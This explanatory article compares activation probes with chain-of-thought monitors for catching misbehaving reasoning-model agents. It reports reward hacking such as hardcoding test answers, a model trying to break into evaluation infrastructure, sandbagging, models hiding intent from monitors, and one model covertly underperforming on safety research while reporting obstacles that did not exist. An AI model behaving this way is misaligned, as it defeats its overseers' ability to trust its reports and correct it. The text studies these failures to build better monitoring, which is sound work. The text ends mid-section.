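# Activation probes and chain-of-thought monitors for detecting misbehaviour in reasoning models

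## What are the two kinds of monitor, and what would replacement require?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. Companies increasingly deploy these models as agents that run commands, edit files and browse the web over many steps with little supervision. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will behave as they intend, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers therefore run monitors alongside the agent, which are automated systems that flag suspicious runs for blocking or review.

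A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is a language model or text classifier that reads the chain of thought and scores it for misbehaviour. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the numbers the monitored model computes internally, rather than text. Probes are appealing replacements for CoT monitors because they add little computation and do not depend on the model writing down its intentions. Whether they can do the same job depends first on what information each monitor receives.

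### What the model writes and what it computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a series of layers that each alter it. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. The network uses the final layer's vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then selects one and adds it to the input for the next step. A 2,000-token chain of thought in a model with 60 layers therefore produces 2,000 tokens of text and 120,000 vectors.

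The chain of thought can carry part of the model's computation as well as describe it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from competing laboratories, AISI and elsewhere, explains why. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current systems, information moves up the layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The paper calls this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguishes it from a propensity to do so, where the model could do the task silently but tends to write anyway. Reinforcement learning on final results does not directly supervise the chain of thought, so the text may also contain plans that the same training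 discourages the model from showing in its answers.

This argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning will appear on hard tasks. A model could still write down the harmless part and keep the incriminating part in its activations. As models improve, they also need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied this ability together with models' control over what they write. They call both imperfect proxies, but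 still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale.

Probes come from older work unrelated to misbehaviour. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what each layer of an image classifier contributes by fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations, without influencing the network itself. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers cannot hold more information about the image than the earlier ones passed on, but they hold it in a form that a simple classifier can use. A successful probe is thus evidence that information is present and easy to read off at some point in the network, but it does not show whether the network acts on that information.

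### One coding run, three monitors

In an invented example, a user asks a model to repair a function that counts the working days between two dates. The project's test file has two cases, with correct answers 5 and 22. The model tries a fix, and the second case fails. It then writes in its chain of thought that holidays are complicated, that the tests cover only two pairs of dates, and that returning 22 for the second pair would make them pass. It adds an if-statement that does this, runs the tests again, and tells the user that the function now works.

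An action-only monitor receives the commands, the edited file, the test output and the closing message. These include the if-statement, but the monitor has to infer that it is a dodge and not a legitimate exception. This would be harder if the model had put the 22 in a table named "holiday corrections". A CoT monitor usually also receives the sentences containing the plan, and Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that such sentences help a good deal.

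The probe receives vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than words. It might take the vectors from one layer for every token of the chain of thought, a few hundred in all, and return a score for each, which the developer must then combine into a score for the run. The developer could instead apply the probe to the user's request, the code edit, or the last token before the answer. This choice strongly affects what a result means. A probe on the user's request would not flag this run, because the request was innocent.

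Published comparisons follow the same pattern. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies models that adjust their reasoning to fit a hint. Its CoT monitor is GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The monitor receives the hinted question, the whole chain of thought, the final answer and a short description of how the hint was planted, and returns a verdict and a score between 0 and 1. The probe receives last-layer activations from just before the final answer.

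Building either kind of monitor requires access to the model that not everyone has. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: internal activations, the raw reasoning trace, a summary that the provider releases in its place, and the explanation that an ordinary user sees. Each step away from the activations can lose information or add distortion. For example, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models given misleading hints, a monitor limited to the visible answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

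### The misbehaviour at issue

Harmful compliance means helping with a request that the model should refuse, such as one for instructions for a weapon. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, as in the coding run. Real cases can go much further than an if-statement. In one cyber evaluation that AISI describes, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. Deception means leading someone to believe something false, as the closing message in the coding run would. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means doing worse on an evaluation than the model could. Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of sandbagging.

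Harmful compliance is usually clear from the request and the reply, so a monitor may not need the chain of thought to detect it. A sandbagged answer looks like an honest mistake, and a monitor may be unable to tell the two apart without the chain of thought or the activations. Good results on harmful requests are therefore weak evidence that a monitor can detect sandbagging.

### Counting hits and false alarms

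Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 runs, 50 of which contain misbehaviour, and flags every run above some threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 40/50 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, 19/950 or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40/59 or 68%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. Accuracy is of little use here because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

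Precision and F1 depend on how common misbehaviour is. In a set of 100,000 runs of which 100 are bad, the same monitor, with the same 80% recall and 2% false positive rate, would catch 80 bad runs and raise 1,998 false alarms. Its precision would drop to under 4% and its F1 to 0.07.

Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad run above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Precision-recall AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Guessing gives about the share of bad runs, which is 0.05 in the table, so values from datasets with different shares are not comparable.

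Published comparisons usually report AUC, which can mislead. Suppose one monitor ranks 60% of bad runs above every harmless run and scatters the rest at random among the harmless ones, while another places every bad run at random within the most suspicious-looking 40% of harmless runs. Both have an AUC of 0.8, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 60% of the bad runs and the second catches 2.5%. Reviewers can look at only so many alarms, so the monitors should be compared on recall at the same false positive rate, set low enough for reviewers to handle. Otherwise a probe can appear better merely because its threshold is looser. The rates must also refer to the same unit, because false alarms on 1% of tokens and on 1% of runs create very different workloads.

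### Faithfulness is not monitorability

Faithfulness is how far a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the evidence a system leaves, including its reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it.

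A trace can be unfaithful and still help a monitor detect misbehaviour. Suppose the model in the coding run wrote that it was returning 22 "to save time", when the real cause was the reward for passing tests. The trace would misstate the motive but still reveal the trick. A trace might also record the true reasoning in a form that the monitor fails to understand.

Li and colleagues provide an example of the latter problem, although their monitor judged whether a security analysis was correct, not whether a model was misbehaving. Reasoning models analysed code for vulnerabilities. Removing one probe-derived direction from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence (p = 0.051) that the stated reasoning step has something to do with the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models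 then judged the analyses, given the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. On exact labels the jury scored 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have scored by always answering "correct". In one case it accepted a confident explanation that null characters caused a buffer overflow, which a human expert rejected as technically wrong.

Much of the evidence usually cited against CoT monitoring comes from tests of faithfulness. In a 2025 Anthropic study, which Exame recounts in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These results are a real warning, but Korbak and colleagues note that such tests mostly use simple questions and do not separate a model's need to reason aloud from its propensity to do so. They therefore cannot show how often a monitor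 would miss a long and difficult act of sabotage.

### Four tests of replacement

The simplest requirement for replacement is that, on the same runs and at the same false positive rate, the probe should catch at least as much misbehaviour as a competently prompted CoT monitor. A probe that falls short of this can still be useful. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that uses probes as an initial filter, tuned to catch as much as possible even if that means some false alarms. The system passes what the probes flag to a language model that reads the reasoning and tool use. The probes determine how much the language model has to read, but they do not replace it.

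A replacement would also need to perform adequately on *unfamiliar cases*. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a topic or phrase that happened to accompany misbehaviour in them rather than the misbehaviour itself. A language model can work from a written description of what to look for, so it has at least a chance of catching cases that nobody labelled. OpenAI is still assessing whether its own probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, Diario TI reports in *OpenAI*, and meanwhile sends a random 5% of the traffic they clear to the next stage anyway.

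Probes have the best opportunity to help where the text shows no sign of misbehaviour. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 11.8% of the hint-influenced cases had no acknowledgement in either the chain of thought or the answer. According to Financial Express, some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought at all, only tool calls, so a probe would have to read the activations on those calls. A meaningful test needs cases like these, because a probe that scores highly on traces with an explicit admission may simply be detecting the admission. When Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether particular reasoning steps were present in a trace, the probes reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but text classifiers given the same passages did about as well. Success on cases where the text shows no sign of misbehaviour would be a reason to add a probe, but would not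 by itself justify switching off the text monitor.

Finally, replacement would require *evidence that a human reviewer can check*. Someone has to decide whether to halt a training run or suspend an agent, and *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, counts investigating incidents as part of oversight, alongside monitoring. A CoT monitor can quote the sentence that triggered the alarm, but access to that text doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. In one AISI simulation that Exame reports, a GPT-6.2 Astra monitor missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read the action log alone, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. The number of records behind those percentages and the reason for the worse result with the chain of thought are not public. Still, a reviewer can check a quoted sentence against the log. A probe supplies a score, perhaps with the tokens where the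 score was highest, so in the coding run the reviewer would still have to find the if-statement.

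## How does an activation probe score a reasoning trace?

To score a run like the coding example, a developer starts with traces already labelled as misbehaviour or harmless, runs the model on each one, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier scores each token, so the developer also needs a rule for combining those scores into one score per trace, and a threshold for raising an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process in unusual detail. Its probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not in the model's reasoning. The paper's formulas apply to any sequence of tokens, including a chain of thought, but its error rates may not hold for reasoning traces.

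### Saving activations and training the classifier

A developer who has the model's weights and the exact text can compute the activations after the model has finished working. Running the model once over the saved trace gives almost the same vectors as capturing them during generation. Raghav (2026) obtained activations this way in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, in an experiment where one AI agent presses another to reveal a secret. The saved text has to include the system prompt and everything else that came before the reasoning, because each token's vector depends on the tokens before it.

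Researchers choose the layer by trial and mostly settle on one near the middle of the network. Kramár and colleagues use the layer halfway through. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They repeatedly held back a fifth of the training data to test each layer. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly, so nearby layers work almost as well. They used layer 31, based on an earlier run. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which tests probes for collusion between agents, averages the scores from layers 16, 18 and 20 of a 40-layer model to avoid relying on a single layer.

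The choice of layer may matter less once the model has written out its reasoning. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), probes on a model that answered directly could predict its final answer only from later layers, with accuracy peaking near the output. In a model that wrote a chain of thought first, accuracy was high at every depth, probably because even the earliest layers receive the text already written as input. These probes predicted answers, not misbehaviour, but the same explanation applies to both. A probe that works as well at an early layer as at a middle one may therefore be detecting what the text says.

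The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It has a vector w containing one weight for each number in an activation vector x. The token's score is w·x, which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. If f is the combined score for a trace and b is a learned constant, the estimated probability of misbehaviour is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f + b))).

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, added up over all the traces:

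loss = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)],

where ℓ is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for a harmless trace. A bad trace with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes count most. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 examples, each with one label for the whole input. Nobody marked the suspicious tokens. A token's score is simply whatever helped the combined scores match the labels, which is a reason for caution when a reviewer treats high-scoring tokens as an explanation.

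A difference-in-means probe is simpler still. The developer averages the activations of the bad examples, averages those of the harmless ones, and subtracts:

w = μ(bad) − μ(harmless).

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses this method to predict whether a model will answer yes or no. It scores a new example by the cosine of the angle between its activation vector and w, so the length of the vector has no effect. The method involves no optimisation, so it has less opportunity to overfit a small dataset. However, it ignores how much each coordinate varies within a group. Suppose the two groups' means differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, but one coordinate varies ten times as much from trace to trace. The difference in means weights both equally, whereas logistic regression would rely mainly on the steadier one.

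Either method can learn the wrong difference between the two groups. Some of the colluding agents in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* were told to collude, and the strongest probe trained on them mostly detected that instruction. A fairer comparison uses agents that all received the same prompt, some of which colluded and some of which refused.

### Combining the token scores

Averaging token scores can dilute a short passage that scores as very suspicious. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, and the model plans to cheat in ten adjacent ones. Those ten score +6 each and the other 990 score −1 each, so the mean is (60 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.93. A harmless trace with every token at −1 would have a mean of −1.00, and ordinary variation between traces could easily hide a difference of 0.07.

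The table gives this mean and four alternatives. Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation vector of token j. The last two probes pass xⱼ through a small neural network, which outputs yⱼ. They also have several "heads", numbered h, which compute separate scores that the probe adds up. Each attention head has two learned vectors, q, which determines a token's weight, and v, which determines what the token contributes. MultiMax heads have only v.

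| Probe | Score for the trace | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ | −0.93 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) with maximum | maxⱼ Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = α(w·xⱼ) + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | +5.99 |
| Maximum of rolling means | maxₜ (1/T) Σⱼ w·xⱼ, over the T tokens ending at t | +6 when T = 10 |
| Attention | Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)] | +5.42 |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ vₕ·yⱼ | +6 |

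The example values for attention and MultiMax assume a single head in which q·y and v·y both equal the token's score. Real heads learn q and v separately.

The EMA probe keeps a running average of token scores, weighted towards recent tokens, and uses the highest value the average reaches as the trace's score. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token's score makes up half of the average. Ten consecutive tokens at +6 then raise the average from −1 to 5.99. The researchers train w as an ordinary mean probe and apply the moving average only when using the probe.

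The rolling-means probe averages every run of T adjacent tokens and keeps the highest average. The width of this window matters. McKenzie and colleagues use 40 tokens, and in the example the best such window would contain ten tokens at +6 and thirty at −1, for a mean of only +0.75. Kramár and colleagues combine the idea with attention. Within each window of ten tokens, their probe computes

Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ),

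and it keeps the highest result over all windows. They chose this version for most of their further tests.

An attention probe without windows can avoid dilution in shorter traces, but not in very long ones. In the example, each suspicious token has e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of an ordinary one, so ten of them outweigh the 990 others. If the same ten tokens appeared in a trace of 100,000 tokens, the score would be −0.31. A head that learned a sharper contrast would work on longer traces, but each additional ordinary token would still reduce the suspicious tokens' share of the weight.

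MultiMax removes this competition by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each head. Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and test programs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take a maximum over tokens, much as MultiMax does.

Dilution also occurs in real models. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies a continuous-thought model, which reasons in six vectors instead of written tokens. When the model formed a misaligned plan and then suppressed it, the early vectors carried the signal and the later ones looked ordinary. Averaging all six left the signal too weak to detect these suppressed plans. A written chain of thought can have thousands of tokens, so averaging could dilute a signal much more.

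A mean can still work better than a maximum when the evidence is spread out. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on user conversations and found that the attention, mean and softmax probes did best (a softmax probe is an attention probe that uses each token's own score to set its weight). They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Probes that took a maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, where a few words may have been decisive. In a reasoning trace, a maximum suits a plan to special-case a test, which may occupy only one sentence. It may miss a bad decision that the model reaches gradually over several pages, because no single window may stand out.

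### False alarms and the threshold

Taking the maximum token score makes false positives more likely on long harmless traces, because every extra token is another chance for a high score. Suppose harmless tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, and the threshold is +4. About 0.6% of these tokens would exceed the threshold, so a probe that scores a trace by its highest token score would flag 99.8% of harmless 1,000-token traces.

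Rolling means reduce this problem. The mean of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.63, so a harmless window would almost never reach +4. But real token scores are not independent. If a model harmlessly discusses how someone might cheat a test, a run of tokens may score high, and averaging over ten of them will not help. Longer traces are also more likely to contain such passages.

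Kramár and colleagues found this trade-off on prompts padded with code, mostly to over 900,000 tokens. The linear mean probe missed 99% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, while the EMA version missed 2% of attacks and flagged 14% of harmless prompts. On short harmless prompts, each probe flagged about 1%.

The developer sets the threshold on validation data that played no part in training, since a probe's scores on its own training examples look better than its scores on new ones. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted error, in which each error rate has a weight:

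- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security

The first weight is so high because attacks are very rare in real traffic. The validation data contained only short prompts, so it could not have shown that the EMA probe's false alarms would rise with length. Setting a threshold for reasoning traces likewise requires harmless traces similar in length to those the monitor will score.

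Raghav instead fixes the false alarm rate by setting the threshold so that 5% of harmless model calls score above it. A call is one request to the model that ends in a reply or a tool command. This makes the workload per call easy to predict, but a run can contain many calls, and Raghav found that stopping a run at any alarm would halt most harmless runs.

### Which tokens to score

A reasoning trace gives the developer more choices of which tokens to score than a prompt does. The probe can score the last token of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* does this, using the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:". Such a probe gives the earliest possible warning, but it cannot detect a plan that the model forms only while reasoning.

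Raghav tested probes at two positions on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons privately before each reply or tool call. One probe scored the last prompt token. The other scored every token of the private reasoning and kept the highest score. Both were meant to identify the calls in which the model was about to leak the secret. On fresh test runs, the prompt probe had an AUC of 0.82 and the reasoning probe had an AUC of 0.91. This suggests that scoring the reasoning helps, but the test had only 26 leaks, and the prompt probe had also reached 0.91 on the earlier development runs.

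Scoring only the reasoning also keeps some irrelevant differences between prompts out of the data. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) runs the model on the prompt and the reasoning together, but saves activations only from the reasoning tokens and averages them into one vector. The prompts contain details of particular games, and a classifier trained on the prompt tokens' activations could learn to recognise those details. Leaving those tokens out doesn't completely remove the prompt's influence, because the activations on the reasoning tokens still depend on it.

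A probe can also score only the last token of each sentence. The model has processed the whole sentence by then, so one vector can summarise it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the activations at the end of each reasoning step and fits a separate logistic regression at every layer, for example to identify which arithmetic operation the step performs. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses sentence ends to track whether a model has settled on its answer. Its probe combines only a limited number of recent sentences, with learned weights. Pooling the whole trace so far would mix early steps with late ones, and the probe could learn how far along the trace is instead of what the model is doing. Neither paper monitors misbehaviour, but a misbehaviour probe could learn the same shortcut if bad traces tended to be longer.

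A developer who wants to stop a run early can also score a partial trace. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), linear probes predicted from part of the chain of thought whether the eventual response would be aligned. Predictions depended on how much of the chain the probe had and how far ahead it had to predict. Surprisingly, probes trained on complete chains did better at this than probes trained specifically for early prediction, so one probe may be able to serve throughout a run. The combining rule has to keep up with the model too. A mean or a maximum is easy to update as each token arrives, and Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe is as well. If A is a head's current score, the next token changes it to

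A + β(v·y − A),

where β is that token's share of all the attention weight so far. The probe needs to store only two numbers per head, however long the trace.

Probes are often applied at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, but a probe there may largely repeat what the model has just written, which a CoT monitor can already read. In *Why2Speak* (2026), models choose a type of intervention and explain their choice, and probes are trained to identify the type from activations. The paper examines cases in which the model stated the wrong type. For the base model, the probe at the end of the reasoning matched the stated type in 40% of these cases and the correct type in 20%. The probe before the reasoning matched the stated type in 26% and the correct type in 35%, though the gap between those two figures could be due to chance. The samples are small, and a version of the model trained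 for accuracy showed no clear change between the two positions.

Some misbehaviour shows only in the model's actions. In the coding run, the developer could score the tokens of the if-statement or the closing message. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses the last token of each public message. A probe trained on reasoning tokens may not work on action tokens, since code and tool commands differ from prose in many ways unrelated to intent. The developer would need to test the probe on action tokens, and probably train it on them too.

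### When the monitored model's activations are unavailable

Outside researchers cannot obtain the activations of most commercial models. They can instead feed a commercial model's transcripts to an open-weight model and train a probe, called a surrogate probe, on the open-weight model's activations.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built activation probes to detect agents misreporting their work. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressures such as conflicting orders or broken files. The researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, and took activations from layer 27 at the tokens the agent had written. They trained separate logistic regressions for false claims, omissions and evasive wording, and scored each run by its highest token score.

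On real runs by Gemini models, the probe for false claims reached an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of harmless turns exceeded it, the probe caught 57% of the 37 deceptive runs. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, it caught only 19%. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of harmless runs of that length.

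This test also could not show whether the surrogate detects anything that a text monitor would miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned the labels by comparing each agent's claims with the record of its actions, so every case labelled deceptive was one that a language model could recognise from that record.

A surrogate receives only the transcript, so two runs with identical text get identical scores, even if the monitored model was honestly mistaken in one and lying in the other. The surrogate's activations come from a different model processing the text. They may bring out patterns that are hard to describe in a prompt, but they contain no information about the monitored model beyond what it wrote. If the provider releases a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, the surrogate receives only the summary.

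How much this loss matters depends on how clearly the text reveals the behaviour. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured part of the loss. Four models gave one-token answers with their reasoning switched off, and monitors had to detect when a planted hint or instruction had changed the answer. The monitors were small trainable additions to the model's own weights, and were more flexible than a linear probe. With the original computations, they reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. When the researchers kept the wording but changed the chat format or added a system prompt, monitors trained on the altered runs reached 0.95 to 0.97. Paraphrasing the input lowered the AUCs to between 0.87 and 0.91. The original computations helped most in cases where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour.

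Most of the signal in these tests therefore did not depend on the exact original computation. But every altered run still went through the same model, which kept its tendency to follow hints. A true surrogate is a different model that may not share that tendency, so it could lose more of the signal. Oldfield and colleagues also added a random vector to a model's activations or subtracted it, and trained a monitor to detect which they had done. The monitor succeeded although the visible text gave no clue, so a surrogate given that text could only have guessed.

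## How does a chain-of-thought monitor work, and how much does its prompt matter?

A developer can build a CoT monitor without labelled traces by giving a language model a trace and a description of what counts as misbehaviour, then asking whether the trace shows any. The monitor's accuracy depends on the description as well as the model, so if a probe outperforms it, the reason may just be a poor prompt.

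### From trace to alarm

The monitor would receive the record of the coding run and a set of instructions, called a rubric. The rubric might tell it to flag a run if the model makes the tests pass without repairing the function. This would include writing in the expected answer for a tested input, whatever justification appears in the code. The rubric might also tell the monitor not to flag a run just because the model considered such a trick and rejected it. Without that instruction, the monitor would flag many honest runs, because reasoning models often mention options they never use.

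The rubric also determines the form of the monitor's reply. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with a language-model monitor that reads users' requests rather than reasoning. It returns a plain verdict, which a program extracts from its answer. A plain verdict fixes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, so a developer who wants a false positive rate of 1% needs a score instead, and can ask the monitor for a number from 0 to 100.

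Language models tend to favour round numbers, which limits the choice of threshold. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless traces, 4 score 90 or more and another 27 score exactly 80. A threshold of 90 gives a false positive rate of 0.4% and a threshold of 80 gives 3.1%, with nothing in between. A developer with access to the monitor's token probabilities can get a finer score from the first word of its reply:

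score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

This works less well if the monitor reasons before it answers, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict and the score ends up close to 0 or 1. The developer can instead run the monitor several times and average the verdicts, which takes several times as much compute.

Very long traces may not fit into one call. A developer can split them into segments and use the highest segment score, but this carries the same risk of false alarms on long traces as taking the maximum over token scores. Splitting can also separate a plan from the action that carries it out, so each segment needs to overlap with the previous one or include a summary of what came before.

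One frontier agent now typically checks another's actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a system for internal use of the model. It covers whole runs, including the chain of thought, and pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI runs a similar system on all external uses of GPT-6 Astra that involve tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

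### Four ways to build the monitor

A monitor that has only a written rubric is *zero-shot*. It is the quickest kind to build, and the developer can extend it to a new type of misbehaviour by adding a sentence to the rubric. But the developer has to foresee borderline cases. For example, a rubric against "cheating on tests" does not make clear whether the model may delete a test that is wrong.

Labelled examples can settle such questions. A *few-shot* monitor receives several traces with the correct verdicts before it reads the new one. But reasoning traces are long, and twenty examples of 10,000 tokens each would add 200,000 tokens to every call. The developer can use short excerpts instead, but choosing them requires knowing which part of each trace matters.

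The monitor can also write its own reasoning before the verdict. In the coding run, it could compare the if-statement with the test file and find that both contain the number 22. This helps most when the evidence is spread over several places, but it can also lead the monitor to accept an innocent explanation for misbehaviour.

*Fine-tuning* changes the monitor's weights to fit the labels. The developer can train a language model to produce the right verdict, or train a smaller text classifier to output a score, using the same cross-entropy loss as a probe. Fine-tuning can use thousands of traces because they don't have to fit into the prompt. A fine-tuned monitor can also learn the same shortcuts as a probe. It resembles a surrogate probe in that both learn from labels and receive only text, but fine-tuning also changes the network that reads the text.

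### An early success and what followed

A simple prompted monitor produced the result that made CoT monitoring prominent. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI reasoning model, from the same family as o3-mini, during training on coding tasks. The model had found tricks that worked on many tasks, such as ending the program before all the tests had run, or raising an exception that made the test system skip them. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it read the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions.

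Those conditions favoured the monitor because the model often stated its intention plainly and the researchers already knew which tricks to look for. When they also rewarded the model for traces that the monitor did not flag, a little of this training reduced cheating, but too much taught the model to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

More recent models reveal less in their chain of thought, at least under pressure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected and could sometimes evade the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of a hidden code in the chain of thought, so it suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.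 GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades CoT monitoring better in some tests, according to an OpenAI summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

This makes counts of flagged runs harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats the difference as evidence of better behaviour, and it may be. But a model that writes fewer incriminating statements would also get fewer flags from a monitor that depends on them.

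A later failure shows how much the rubric's definition of misbehaviour can matter. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra adding unnecessary preparatory steps to safety research, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them as misalignment, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the prompt described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research.

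A monitor told to check whether the model decided to sabotage its task would miss most of these sessions. It might catch some of them if it were told to check whether each reported obstacle appears in the logs. The traces often contained a brief ethical doubt, but a monitor that flagged every such doubt would also flag models that were properly cautious. The behaviour may not have been strategic. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the model may have found the tasks dubious and not wanted to refuse openly. The developer has to decide whether that counts as misbehaviour before any monitor can detect it reliably.

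### How prompt optimisation works

Instead of guessing at better wording, a developer can have a program search for it. GEPA, a method that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to read the mistakes a prompt produces and rewrite the prompt. To apply it to a CoT monitor, the developer divides the labelled traces into a feedback set, a selection set and a test set. The search then goes through these steps:

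1. Run the monitor with its current prompt on a few traces from the feedback set, and save its verdicts and reasons.
2. Give these to a second language model along with the correct labels, and ask it to explain the errors and write a better prompt.
3. Run the monitor with the new prompt on the same few traces, and discard the prompt if the results do not improve.
4. Score a prompt that survives on the whole selection set, and add it to a pool of candidates.
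5. Pick a prompt from the pool and start again, until the budget runs out.
6. Take the best prompt from the pool and score it once on the test set.

Suppose the initial prompt only tells the monitor to flag cheating. The monitor flags an honest trace in which the model considered copying the expected answer but decided against it, and it misses the coding run because the model never used a word like "cheat". The second model might add to the prompt that a trick counts only if it appears in the final code, and that a returned value copied from a test file is suspicious whatever the model calls it. Unlike a probe's weights, these changes are in plain language, so a person can read them and remove a bad one.

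GEPA does not always continue from the prompt with the highest average, because a weaker prompt may give correct verdicts on traces that the top-scoring one gets wrong. In this invented example, 1 means a correct verdict on a trace in the selection set.

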